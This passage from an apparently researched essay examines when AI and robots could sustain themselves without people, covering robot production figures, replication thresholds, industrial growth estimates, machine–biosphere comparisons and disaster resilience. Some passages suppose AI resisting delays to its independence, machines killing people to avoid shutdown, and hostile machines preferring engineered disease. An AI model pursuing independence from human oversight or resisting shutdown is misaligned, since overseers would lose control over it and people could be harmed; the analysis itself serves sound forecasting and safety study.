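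In a later plan, the industry would make only some of its own equipment at first. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2017) estimates that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start an industry that eventually supplied itself. People would operate the machines remotely at the start, and the industry would gradually make more of its own equipment and come to run itself.

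Getting robots to build other robots is the easier part of the problem. In 1980, according to Freitas and Zachary, the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots under the supervision of about 100 people. But a plant like that needs steel, chips and electricity from an economy that people run.

### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who with Yutaka Matsuo recommended handing control to digital life, proposes 21 technologies that machines would need to survive alone (*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, 2024). They cover hardware, resources, sensing, learning and communication. Many meet basic engineering needs, such as self-repair, spare parts and a sustainable energy supply. Others would hold a society of machines together, including ethical rules for AI systems to follow among themselves.

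Yamakawa had language models rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century away) in four situations: with people on hand to help, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. Three runs with ChatGPT and one with Google's Gemini gave broadly similar results, rating the technologies as harder to develop with less human help and self-replication as among the hardest. Yamakawa concluded that AI starting from the technology of the time would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human support.

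A second run with Gemini reversed the order. It rated the technologies easiest for AI systems alone in space, with most scores at 2.5, which implies a few decades at most. Yamakawa suggests why this might be true, citing plentiful sunlight and no competition with people, among other reasons. But a method that can give opposite answers when repeated with the same model is a poor basis for a forecast. Even the four runs that agreed are weak support for one another, because the models had learned from much the same text. ChatGPT had also helped to write the list, and one of the ChatGPT versions that rated it had no information from after September 2021.

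Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much. The list is more useful, because engineers can check each item against real machines. He also points out that people have bargaining power as long as AI needs their physical help, so they might choose to delay its independence. This is close to Samuel Butler's view that dependence would make machines treat people well, but Yamakawa adds that AI systems that wanted to survive might resent the delay and resist it.

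### Ten years or fifty?

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They agree on what self-sufficient AI is but not on when it will arrive. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

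Lee's first doubt is about robot hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions, so it can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Dancing is easier for robots than this. The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggests that robot hands might combine several kinds of sensor, just as self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for the limits of cameras. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, for example with bigger knobs.

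Lee is more worried about durability and the cost of repairs. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying, however clever it is. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with the abilities of a person to 100 million or more affordable robots.

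Lee's experience of earlier robots supports this caution. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots at work on a university campus and wrote that such machines seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed.

Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their brains rather than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, and a forecaster could extrapolate the trend in robot production, as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but says this doesn't help predict when a robot will become reliable enough. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but predicting when it would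 reach 99.99% proved very hard.

They also disagree about *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know details such as the settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such tasks because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks through reading and experiment. The profit argument is stronger for chipmaking, where demand far exceeds supply, than for the thousands of more ordinary industries that chipmakers depend on. For those industries, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any physical job.

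Cotra also considers routes that do not depend on humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might develop tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology, that need no conventional factories. Lee thinks sufficiently capable AI would probably find a solution like this, but that it might take decades. This possibility explains part of the difference between their forecasts, and progress in robotics would not resolve that part of their disagreement.

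### How many people does AI need today?

Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and count the people needed to sustain the present AI population, which she guesses is tens of millions. She wants to track this number as it falls, because an AI population that needed only a thousand people would depend far less on humanity's goodwill than one that needed a million.

Lee expects the number of people needed to fall slowly. Specialised machines can often do 95 to 99% of a job, but someone in the right place still has to do the rest. If an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, a worker in Taiwan can't free a jammed machine there. He therefore expects people and robots to keep complementing each other for a long time. But he also thinks AI could be capable of making all of a society's high-level decisions, with people doing the physical work, at least a decade before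 robots could take over that work.

The two largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would look for better robot hands, rising production, and robots that cope with small changes in their surroundings. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots grew quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair. He treats humanoids as a special warning sign because a robot that can replace a person anywhere could also do the last few percent of a job that specialised machines leave to people. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the number of people in the chain as a sign.

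### Humanoid robots in 2026

The number of robots, Lee's first test, rose rapidly in 2026. *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) puts worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at 13,317. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone.

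Estimates for that half-year vary widely. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of an industry body, who said that China had shipped more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* cites a market research firm's estimate that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 8,400 units, or 44% of the market, which implies a total of only about 19,000. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as a humanoid. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, left out its wheeled models when it announced in August that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

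Robot production is growing fast. AGIBOT took almost two years to build its first 1,000 robots and about another year to reach 5,000, but only three months to build the next 5,000 (AGIBOT, 2026). In November the Chinese company PrimeBOT reached 10,000 of its small "personal" robots, which start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), having doubled its total in two weeks. Global Times also reports that China expects to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If that annual output doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2036, which would fit Cotra's forecast if the robots were good enough.

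There is less evidence that the robots are good enough. AGIBOT reports that its robots at a car-parts factory complete a task in as little as 12.97 seconds, with a success rate above 99%. At that speed, a robot makes about 278 attempts an hour, so a failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly three failures an hour for someone to deal with. In an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation. They did real factory work, but for an average of less than four hours a day.

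Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that manufacturers have shown they can build humanoids in large numbers and now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many. Sales figures are a poor guide to this, because a robot that greets visitors in a showroom and one that can repair a power station each count as one sale. The most useful figures for Lee's second test would be how long robots work between breakdowns, what repairs cost, and how often another robot can do them.

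### When robots can replace themselves

The life of a robot matters because a population has to replace its losses before it can grow. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a threshold. Nearly all humanoids today come from factories that people organise, so the paper adds a hypothetical second source, robots that contribute to making more robots. For that source on its own, it defines the ratio of production to losses as

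P(a) = (r/d) × exp(Ka).

Here *a* is the number of working robots in billions, *r* is the number of new robots that each robot helps to produce per year when the population is small, and *d* is the share of robots that retire each year. *K* describes how productivity changes as the population grows. It is positive if growth makes each robot more productive, for example through specialisation, and negative if robots get in each other's way or run short of materials. The population grows through its own work only when *P* is greater than 1.

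Suppose each robot produces 0.05 new robots a year and lasts ten years on average, so r = 0.05 and d = 0.10. A small population then replaces only half its losses and shrinks without human factories. If K = 2, productivity rises steeply as the population grows, and P reaches 1 at about 350 million robots. Above that number, the population would grow without human factories.

These values are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on K.

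| Feedback K | Robots needed for P = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 350 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 6.9 billion |
| 0 or below | Never reached |

Nobody has measured K, because robots do not yet make more robots in this way. Zaccone and colleagues mostly consider values between −0.15 and 0.10, far below 2. With the same r and d, even a K of 0.10 would require nearly as many robots as there are people.

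How long robots last could matter more than how many there are. With K = 2, the threshold would rise to about 690 million if robots lasted only five years. If they lasted 25 years, there would be no threshold, because even a small population would produce 1.25 new robots for each one it lost. Zaccone and colleagues varied five uncertain quantities in more than 4,000 simulated cases to see how productive robots would have to be to outnumber people by 2100. The average working life of a robot had the strongest influence on the answer, which supports Lee's emphasis on durability.

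A humanoid population could pass the threshold and still be smaller than the human population. In the paper's baseline, which assumes a billion humanoids by 2050, human-run factories bring the total to about 4 billion in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. Passing the threshold also would not prove that the humanoids were self-sufficient. The single number *r* combines mining, energy, chips, assembly and transport, and Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that full autonomy would require all of these linked chains to work without people. P might stay well above 1 for years because people were still supplying the chips.

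### How fast could an automated economy grow?

If machines achieved closure, their numbers could increase quickly. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with current production methods. The estimate starts from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Combined with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out, these tables give the von Neumann growth rate, which is the highest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

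Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which $100 worth of factories can produce $70 worth of new factories a year, while $10 worth of old ones wear out. The stock grows at 60% a year and, with continuous reinvestment, doubles in about 14 months. The real calculation covers all 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest, which contains much more machinery and metal production than the present economy.

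The calculation assumes that robots and computers replace workers, and it includes their cost. A $30,000 robot body, working almost without a break, does the work of about four people. After allowances for poorer ores and construction time, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if factories run at an emergency pace and in nine months if they never stop. If part of the output goes to consumption instead of new factories, the illustrative doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

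Today's economy could not start growing at that speed immediately because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*. Shifting production to the fastest-growing mix would take several years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also expect growth to come in stages, with AI first directing human workers, then robots running factories by themselves, and then nanotechnology.

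The one-year estimate concerns how quickly an AI population might grow after reaching self-sufficiency. It assumes that the automation already exists, so it does not help settle whether Cotra or Lee is right. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, so on this analysis they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

The most disputed part of the estimate is chip production. Computing accounts for little of the capital in the calculation, because one $425,000 unit of data-centre capacity replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers replaced depends on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the economy would still double in just over two years at current factory hours. But if matching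 a person took 100 times as much computing, each unit would replace only about one worker.

Critics also doubt that money alone could make chip production grow so fast. Fabs depend on very complex equipment with long delivery times, and after four doublings the economy would need 16 times as many chips. Defenders of the estimate reply that the industry could expand early enough to allow for delays, and that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to hold back the rest. They admit that none of them had studied the question in detail, and that the broader industry categories in the data could hide a shortage. Input-output tables record what a fab costs but not how long people or machines take to learn to run it, so they could also miss a shortage of know-how.

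## How do machines compare with living things in the biosphere?

An AI population that ran its own mines and factories would join a biosphere whose members have gathered energy and built and repaired their own bodies for more than three billion years. Machines are far better than living things at some of these tasks and far worse at others, and which is better often depends on the unit of measurement.

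### Catching sunlight

A commercial solar panel turns about 22% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while a field crop stores only about 1% as plant matter. Including the weight of the equipment changes the comparison. The figures below are rough and assume average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre.

| | Crop | Solar panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sunlight captured | 1% | 22% |
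| Average power per square metre of ground | 2 W | 44 W |
| Weight per square metre (dry leaves, or panel) | 0.2 kg | 11 kg |
| Average power per kilogram | 10 W | 4 W |

The crop has a higher figure than the panel in the last row because leaves are thin and a panel is mostly glass. Counting stems and roots would eliminate that difference, though the panel's figure would also fall if it included steel supports and cables.

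A plant stores energy as sugar and uses some of it to grow more leaves, whereas a solar panel produces electricity only in daylight and cannot make another panel. A panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and then works for 25 years or more. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double its mass in two or three days. Panels would therefore outcompete plants on a fixed area of land, but plants recover much faster after most of them are lost.

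### A brain and a server

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Towards Green AI* (2024) gives a power rating of 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, an AI processor module, and describes a server with eight of them. Those eight modules draw as much power as 280 brains.

The brain's energy advantage over a server depends on how many people's thinking the server can do, since it can work on many requests at once. A server would use 5,600 watts per person if it did the thinking of only one person, and 43 watts per person if it did the thinking of 130, which is what the estimate of a one-year doubling time assumed for a unit of data-centre capacity. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The brain also needs a body, which brings the total to about 100 watts, and the farms that feed it use far more energy than their food contains.

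Developing a human brain takes some 20 years of food and schooling. *Towards Green AI* puts the emissions from manufacturing an H100 module at about 200 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, powering the module would emit that much in a month. Running an AI chip therefore soon takes more energy than making it.

Living things still exchange far more information than machines do. Koberlein (2023), in *Humanity will out-communicate all life on Earth within 90 years, say researchers*, reports an estimate of 10²⁴ bits per second for the biosphere and 10¹⁵ for digital technology, which would overtake the biosphere within a century if it kept growing at its historical rate. But the number of bits is a poor measure of fitness, because a chemical signal may control when a bacterium divides, while much internet traffic is video.

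### Elements and repair

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, took apart an Nvidia A100, an older AI module that weighs about 1.5 kg, and found 32 elements in it. It contained 1,374 grams of copper, nearly all of it in the heat sink, and only 13 grams of silicon. Living things need 20 or more elements, compared with the A100's 32, although four (oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen) make up about 96% of a human body.

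The larger difference is how easy the elements are to get. A plant takes carbon from the air and hydrogen from water, whereas copper makes up less than 0.01% of the Earth's crust and has to be mined. Engineers could replace much of that copper with aluminium, which is over a thousand times more common. Living things face shortages too. In many lakes, for example, a lack of phosphorus limits growth. The A100 figures leave out the plastics, which Falk and colleagues burned off before the analysis, and the machinery used to make the module.

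The clearest advantage living things have over machines is that they repair themselves. A human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, weighing some 80 grams, while it keeps working, but a processor cannot replace a worn-out transistor. Falk and colleagues cite a study that followed 18,688 Nvidia processors for nearly seven years and found that failures needing intervention clustered around 2.8 years. They expect processors to last one to three years under heavy use, less than the five to seven that AI Impacts assumes.

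However, a technician can replace a dead processor and reload its data from a backup, which nobody can do with a brain. A data centre with plenty of spare parts is in some ways easier to repair than a person, but if the parts run out, it has nothing like the body's ability to heal a cut.

Living things also assemble themselves under mild conditions. With enough food, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes at body temperature. Making a silicon crystal requires melting the silicon at 1,414 °C. However, machines can use materials that no organism can make, such as pure silicon crystals and steel.

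### Heat, cold, salt and dust

In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), the British scientist James Lovelock describes testing in the 1940s how much heat skin can tolerate. He and a colleague burned themselves because they did not want to burn rabbits. A copper rod caused a first-degree burn in one minute at 50 °C and in one second at 60 °C. Some chips for cars work at 125 °C, slightly above the limit of about 120 °C for the hardiest microbes.

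Machines do worse than living things in some other conditions. Charging most lithium-ion batteries below freezing damages them, whereas Arctic foxes stay active at −40 °C. Seawater corrodes steel and short-circuits electronics, but mangroves grow in it. NASA's InSight lander worked for four years on Mars, where no known animal could have lived for an hour, until dust covered its solar panels and ended its work in 2022.

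Comparing one machine with the whole of life is unfair, because a single species can't live everywhere either. A mangrove dies in a hard frost, and an Arctic fox would not last long in a hot spring. Life copes with all these places because it has millions of species. A machine population would also need many designs, each with its own parts and factories.

### Robots that take parts from other robots

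Some researchers are trying to give machines the abilities they lack. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams, stretches from 28 to 43 cm, and joins other links with magnets at its ends. The researchers count growth as "robot metabolism" only if the robots take in nothing but energy and parts, and no outside machine helps to assemble them.

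Six separate links crawled together to form flat shapes, which merged and folded into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope over 66% faster. In another test, a robot dropped a link whose battery had run down and replaced it with one it found. Robots that broke apart after crawling off a 30 cm ledge sometimes put themselves back together, though on several attempts the pieces rolled away.

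A human operator controlled the links from a keyboard throughout. Folding the first tetrahedron took dozens of attempts, during which the researchers kept adjusting the track. One robot lifted others into shape in three of the final ten attempts. People make each link, using more than $200 in materials. The robots can rearrange and replace modules, but they cannot mend a broken motor or make a new magnet. Like von Neumann's machine, they depend on someone to supply their spare parts.

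Other groups start with living cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Michael Levin and colleagues reported that *xenobots*, swimming clusters of about 3,000 frog cells, could push loose cells into piles that grew into new swimming clusters. C-shaped clusters, a design found by computer, repeated this for more rounds than spheres did. The process stopped when the researchers stopped supplying loose cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, and the cells' play improved within five minutes. The neurons run on sugar instead of electricity, but they need a warm, sterile incubator, and nobody can copy what they have learned to another dish.

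Software does not yet match living things either. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) cites a recent overview which concluded that no virtual system had yet combined self-maintenance, agency and open-ended adaptation.

### Lovelock's cool planet

Even if machines could one day do all this for themselves, they might still need the biosphere to keep the Earth habitable. Lovelock argued that they would. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. According to this hypothesis, living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system.

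Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes his 1983 computer model of how living things could regulate a planet's temperature without planning. An imaginary planet has black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm the planet, and white daisies, which reflect sunlight and cool it. White daisies spread when the planet gets hotter, which lowers the temperature, and black daisies spread when it gets too cold. Lovelock argued that organisms on Earth have cooled the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Much of that carbon now lies in chalk and limestone, which contain the shells of tiny sea creatures.

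Lovelock's *Novacene* predicts that machines will soon design themselves and become vastly more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, though they would have no human parts. He thought that even they could not survive on Earth if its average surface temperature, now about 15 °C, passed 47 °C. Many chips work at higher temperatures than that, but he argued that beyond this limit water vapour from the oceans would trap more and more heat until the Earth became like Venus.

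Machines would therefore have a reason to preserve the organisms that keep the planet cool. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock expected this to protect people too, though perhaps as pets or exhibits.

That last step is weak, because the organisms that remove carbon dioxide are mainly plants and algae. A machine that followed Lovelock's reasoning could look after the algae and ignore people. According to *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019), Lovelock also imagined machines cooling the Earth without algae, by covering large areas with mirrors. He thought they might later replace green plants with electricity-generating ones, which would make oxygen levels plummet, and he wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die".

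The danger is also remote, because the Sun grows only about 1% brighter every 100 million years. In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Lovelock said that machines thinking 10,000 times faster than people might not worry about something so far off. His argument therefore gives machines a reason to protect some of the biosphere until they have an easier way to cool the planet.

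### Competition for land and energy

Machines need no food, and they would be better off without oxygen, which rusts steel. Solar and nuclear power stations work without oxygen. Data centres and chip factories use a lot of water, but they don't need living things to supply it. An AI population might therefore lose little if the biosphere died, and it could gain the land.

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Falk and colleagues, or an average of roughly 47 gigawatts. At 44 watts per square metre, about 1,100 square kilometres of solar panels could supply that, an area the size of Hong Kong. If that area doubled every year, the panels would cover nearly all the land on Earth after 17 years. This calculation is not a forecast, since shortages of materials could slow growth and machines could use other sources of energy. But it shows that modest use today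 would be little protection if the machine population kept doubling.

Nuclear power needs much less land, but nearly all the energy it releases ends up as heat. If machines generated 60 times as much power as humanity uses now, they would add about 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by a degree or two. They could avoid the limits on both land and heat by moving their industry into space, an option Lovelock also considered.

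### The substrate-needs argument

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that self-sufficient machines would make the Earth lethal even if they began with aims that people approved of. They call their theory "substrate-needs convergence", where a *substrate* is the physical material that something is made of. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* and the nine-step summary *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* set out the reasoning.

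As the population replaces its worn-out parts, the new parts, software and connections always have some effects that nobody foresaw. Suppose one chip factory releases a vapour that dries the air around it. Its robots rust less, so it produces more, and the machines build other factories like it. Nobody decided to dry the air, but the change spreads because it helps the equipment that caused it. Over many such rounds, the environment shifts towards conditions that suit machines.

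Those conditions would not suit people. The human body needs steady, moderate warmth for its chemistry, whereas chips are chemically stable in use, and making them involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Landry and Ellen think no control system could catch all the harmful changes, because any model of the world is simpler than the world. WillPetillo (2024) concludes in *Substrate Needs Convergence* that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

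Remmelt cites an estimate by Landry that this would wipe out whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He expects it to happen quickly because machines can copy software instantly, build hardware in days or months and put existing functions to new uses. These reasons support a fast process, but not the specific figure of 500 years.

### Could a planning population limit itself?

The most disputed premise is that keeping machines to their original aims would take more control than any system could have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls the argument plausible and leaves the proof of this premise to others. When a reader asked for the proof, the reply was a request for patience and did not include one.

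One critic of Remmelt's article objects that intelligent planning works much faster than natural selection. Machines could compare their software with that of many copies and switch off any that had changed. The researcher Anders Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that once the parts of a system are reliable enough, combining them can make the whole far more reliable. If three systems each make an error 1% of the time and the majority decides, the group errs about 0.03% of the time, or 0.001% with five systems. This works only if the systems err independently, which exact copies often do not.

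Remmelt replies that such methods can correct a damaged file but not a whole economy. A file has a correct version to compare it with, and there is no correct version of the world's mines, factories and rivers. A commenter defending the theory cites Boeing, which had a door panel come off a plane in flight even after two fatal crashes had led to closer checks.

This reply shows that control will be imperfect, but it can still be enough. As the earlier filtering example showed, people can eliminate a harmful variant without catching every copy. The exception is a variant that the filter cannot detect at all, and Remmelt relies on this exception when he argues that error correction favours changes that escape detection.

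A change that was killing all organic life seems unlikely to stay hidden, because machines could measure oxygen, temperature and poisons, and dying animals would reveal dangers that the instruments weren't designed to detect. But noticing damage is often easier than giving up whatever causes it. People discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and agreed in 1987 to phase them out, but they went on adding lead to petrol for decades after doctors had warned against it.

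A better argument for the theory is that people depend on the biosphere, so damage to it eventually hurts them and gives them a reason to stop. Machines would have only the temporary reason that Lovelock described, and after that they would have to keep caring about organic life for its own sake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI could preserve such values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one method, storing the original system and reloading it to check whether its successors still follow their original goals.

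If that worked, a population that started out wanting to protect the biosphere could probably do so. It wouldn't help if the original system never cared about living things, or if competing groups of machines gained by ignoring the checks. The substrate-needs argument identifies a real pressure on self-sufficient machines but has not shown that it always prevails.

### Would nature outlast humanity?

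Nature might not recover if an AI population killed humanity, because the AIs would still be there, using the sunlight and minerals that a recovering forest would need. Many people expect nature to recover if humanity dies out, as forest has spread over the abandoned land around Chernobyl. That expectation is reasonable for a nuclear war, because the war would end.

Nature could survive anyway. Machines might kill people to avoid being switched off or having to face rival machines, but trees pose neither threat. Machines that even slightly preferred to keep nature might spare the Earth because they had other planets to use, though the same preference could lead them to spare people too. Machines might also run out of rarer elements after using only a small part of the Earth, which is mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium.

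Life has survived a similar change. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic microbes began to build up in the air, poisoning much of the life at the time. Descendants of the older microbes still live in mud, in animals' guts and kilometres underground. Machines that covered the land with solar panels would destroy the forests long before they reached these microbes, so whether nature would survive depends on whether "nature" means forests or bacteria.

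## Would machines survive disasters better than people?

To outlast a disaster, a population has to survive the event, get through the shortages that follow, and then rebuild. Machines can endure shortages better than people, but they are worse at rebuilding. A server in dry storage can go without power for years and then start normally, whereas a person dies after a few days without water. But a room full of servers cannot make another server, while a few families with seeds and hand tools can raise another generation.

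The answer also depends on whether the machines are self-sufficient. People supply today's AI systems with power, parts and repairs, so a disaster that killed enough people would stop those systems too.

### Disease

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, and the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people worldwide, nearly 3% of humanity. Germs cannot infect machines, but a bad enough pandemic would still stop today's machines. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) lists mass death and absence from work among the events that could shut down power grids and industry around the world.

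Self-sufficient machines would have a clear advantage over people. If they were hostile, an engineered disease would suit them better than a nuclear war, which would destroy power stations and factories they needed. But killing most of a population is much easier than killing all of it. When the myxoma virus first spread in Australia in the 1950s, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but the survivors bred and their descendants were more resistant. Several engineered diseases released together might leave fewer survivors than any natural disease has.

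### Years of weak sunlight

Soot from burning cities, sulphates from a huge volcanic eruption or debris from an asteroid impact could dim sunlight for years. García Martínez and colleagues cite models in which a nuclear war cuts world production of staple crops by about 90% in the worst year. World food stocks would last only about six months. In the same models, more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia if international food trade stopped.

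Those models assume 4,400 warheads and 150 million tonnes of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario. It finds major uncertainties at every step, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the soot would rise. The committee did no modelling, so it does not offer a lower death toll. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

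Good management would save many people. Farm animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and even chickens need about eight calories of feed for every calorie of food they provide. García Martínez and colleagues report that giving those crops to people, along with rationing and less waste, could raise the food supply in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of what humanity needs. The famine would still be worse than any in history. But New Zealand, Australia and Uruguay might be able to feed their own people without changing how they use their crops, so humanity would probably not die out.

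Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, examines a more extreme case, in which every crop on Earth dies without warning and none can grow again. Even in September, when US food stocks are lowest, they would last 21 to 22 months with strict rationing. In that time the country could build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Feeding everyone this way would take about 16% of US gas production, 6% of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, and Richards sees little room for error. The plan also assumes that industry is undamaged, which would not be true after a nuclear war.

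Machines do not eat, so they would have an easier time after a disaster. Solar panels produce less power under a dark sky but recover as it clears, whereas a farmer who misses the growing season has to wait a year for the next one. Nuclear and gas power stations need no sunlight. During a war, however, machines could do worse than people. Power stations and factories are obvious targets, and a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics across a continent without hurting anyone on the ground.

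An asteroid about 10 km across, like the one that wiped out roughly three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, would be harder for both people and machines to withstand. People in deep shelters with large food stocks might survive, and so might buried computers, but the computers would also need surviving mines and factories somewhere.

### A solar storm like that of 1859

The strongest geomagnetic storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, made sparks fly from telegraph equipment and gave operators electric shocks. Such storms begin when the Sun throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives slowly varying currents through long power lines and into transformers, which can overheat. These currents also make the transformers disrupt the grid's voltage, which may collapse even if no equipment breaks. A weaker storm in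 March 1989 blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds and left more than six million people without power for about nine hours.

Estimates of the outages from a solar storm as strong as that of 1859 vary widely. The insurance market Lloyd's (2013), in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid*, expected such a storm roughly every 150 years and put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of losing power for between 16 days and two years. Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026), in *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, cite a newer estimate that 5.1 million Americans would lose power in a storm expected once in 250 years. They estimate that 535,000 of the people affected by such a storm would be in Virginia, about 6% of the state. Both newer figures include only outages from overheated transformers and leave out voltage collapse, so the total could be much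 higher, though many of those people would get power back sooner. The US Geological Survey (2025) expects disruption to last days or weeks at worst.

The longest blackouts would come from broken transformers, because a replacement can take 5 to 16 months to arrive. The United States has about 2,000 of the largest kind, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger estimated in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (2024) that even a storm expected once in 10,000 years would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. They say reviewers found flaws in the model and its regional results could be wrong by orders of magnitude, but they do not think a corrected model would show that a global catastrophe is likely.

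Satellites are more exposed. *CosmicDancePro* (2026) reports that a moderate solar storm in February 2022 brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. 24/7 Space News' *Flying through the biggest solar storm ever recorded* (2025) describes a European Space Agency drill that simulated a repeat of the 1859 solar storm. In the drill, the storm made the upper atmosphere swell, which could increase the drag on satellites in low orbits by 400%, and the agency's specialists concluded that no spacecraft would be safe.

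Operators would then struggle to steer satellites away from one another. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculate that if all steering had stopped in June 2025, two objects would have passed close enough to collide after an average of 5.5 days, compared with 164 days in 2018. By their formula, the chance of such a near miss or collision within 24 hours rose from 0.6% in 2018 to 17% in 2025. One collision would not quickly destroy the other satellites, because a chain reaction of debris takes decades or centuries to develop.

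A geomagnetic storm therefore harms machines first, and people mainly through the machines they depend on. But the flare gives warning of the storm. In the European drill, controllers had 15 hours after the flare before the particle cloud arrived, which is long enough to switch off vulnerable equipment if someone is willing to accept a deliberate blackout.

### Months without a grid

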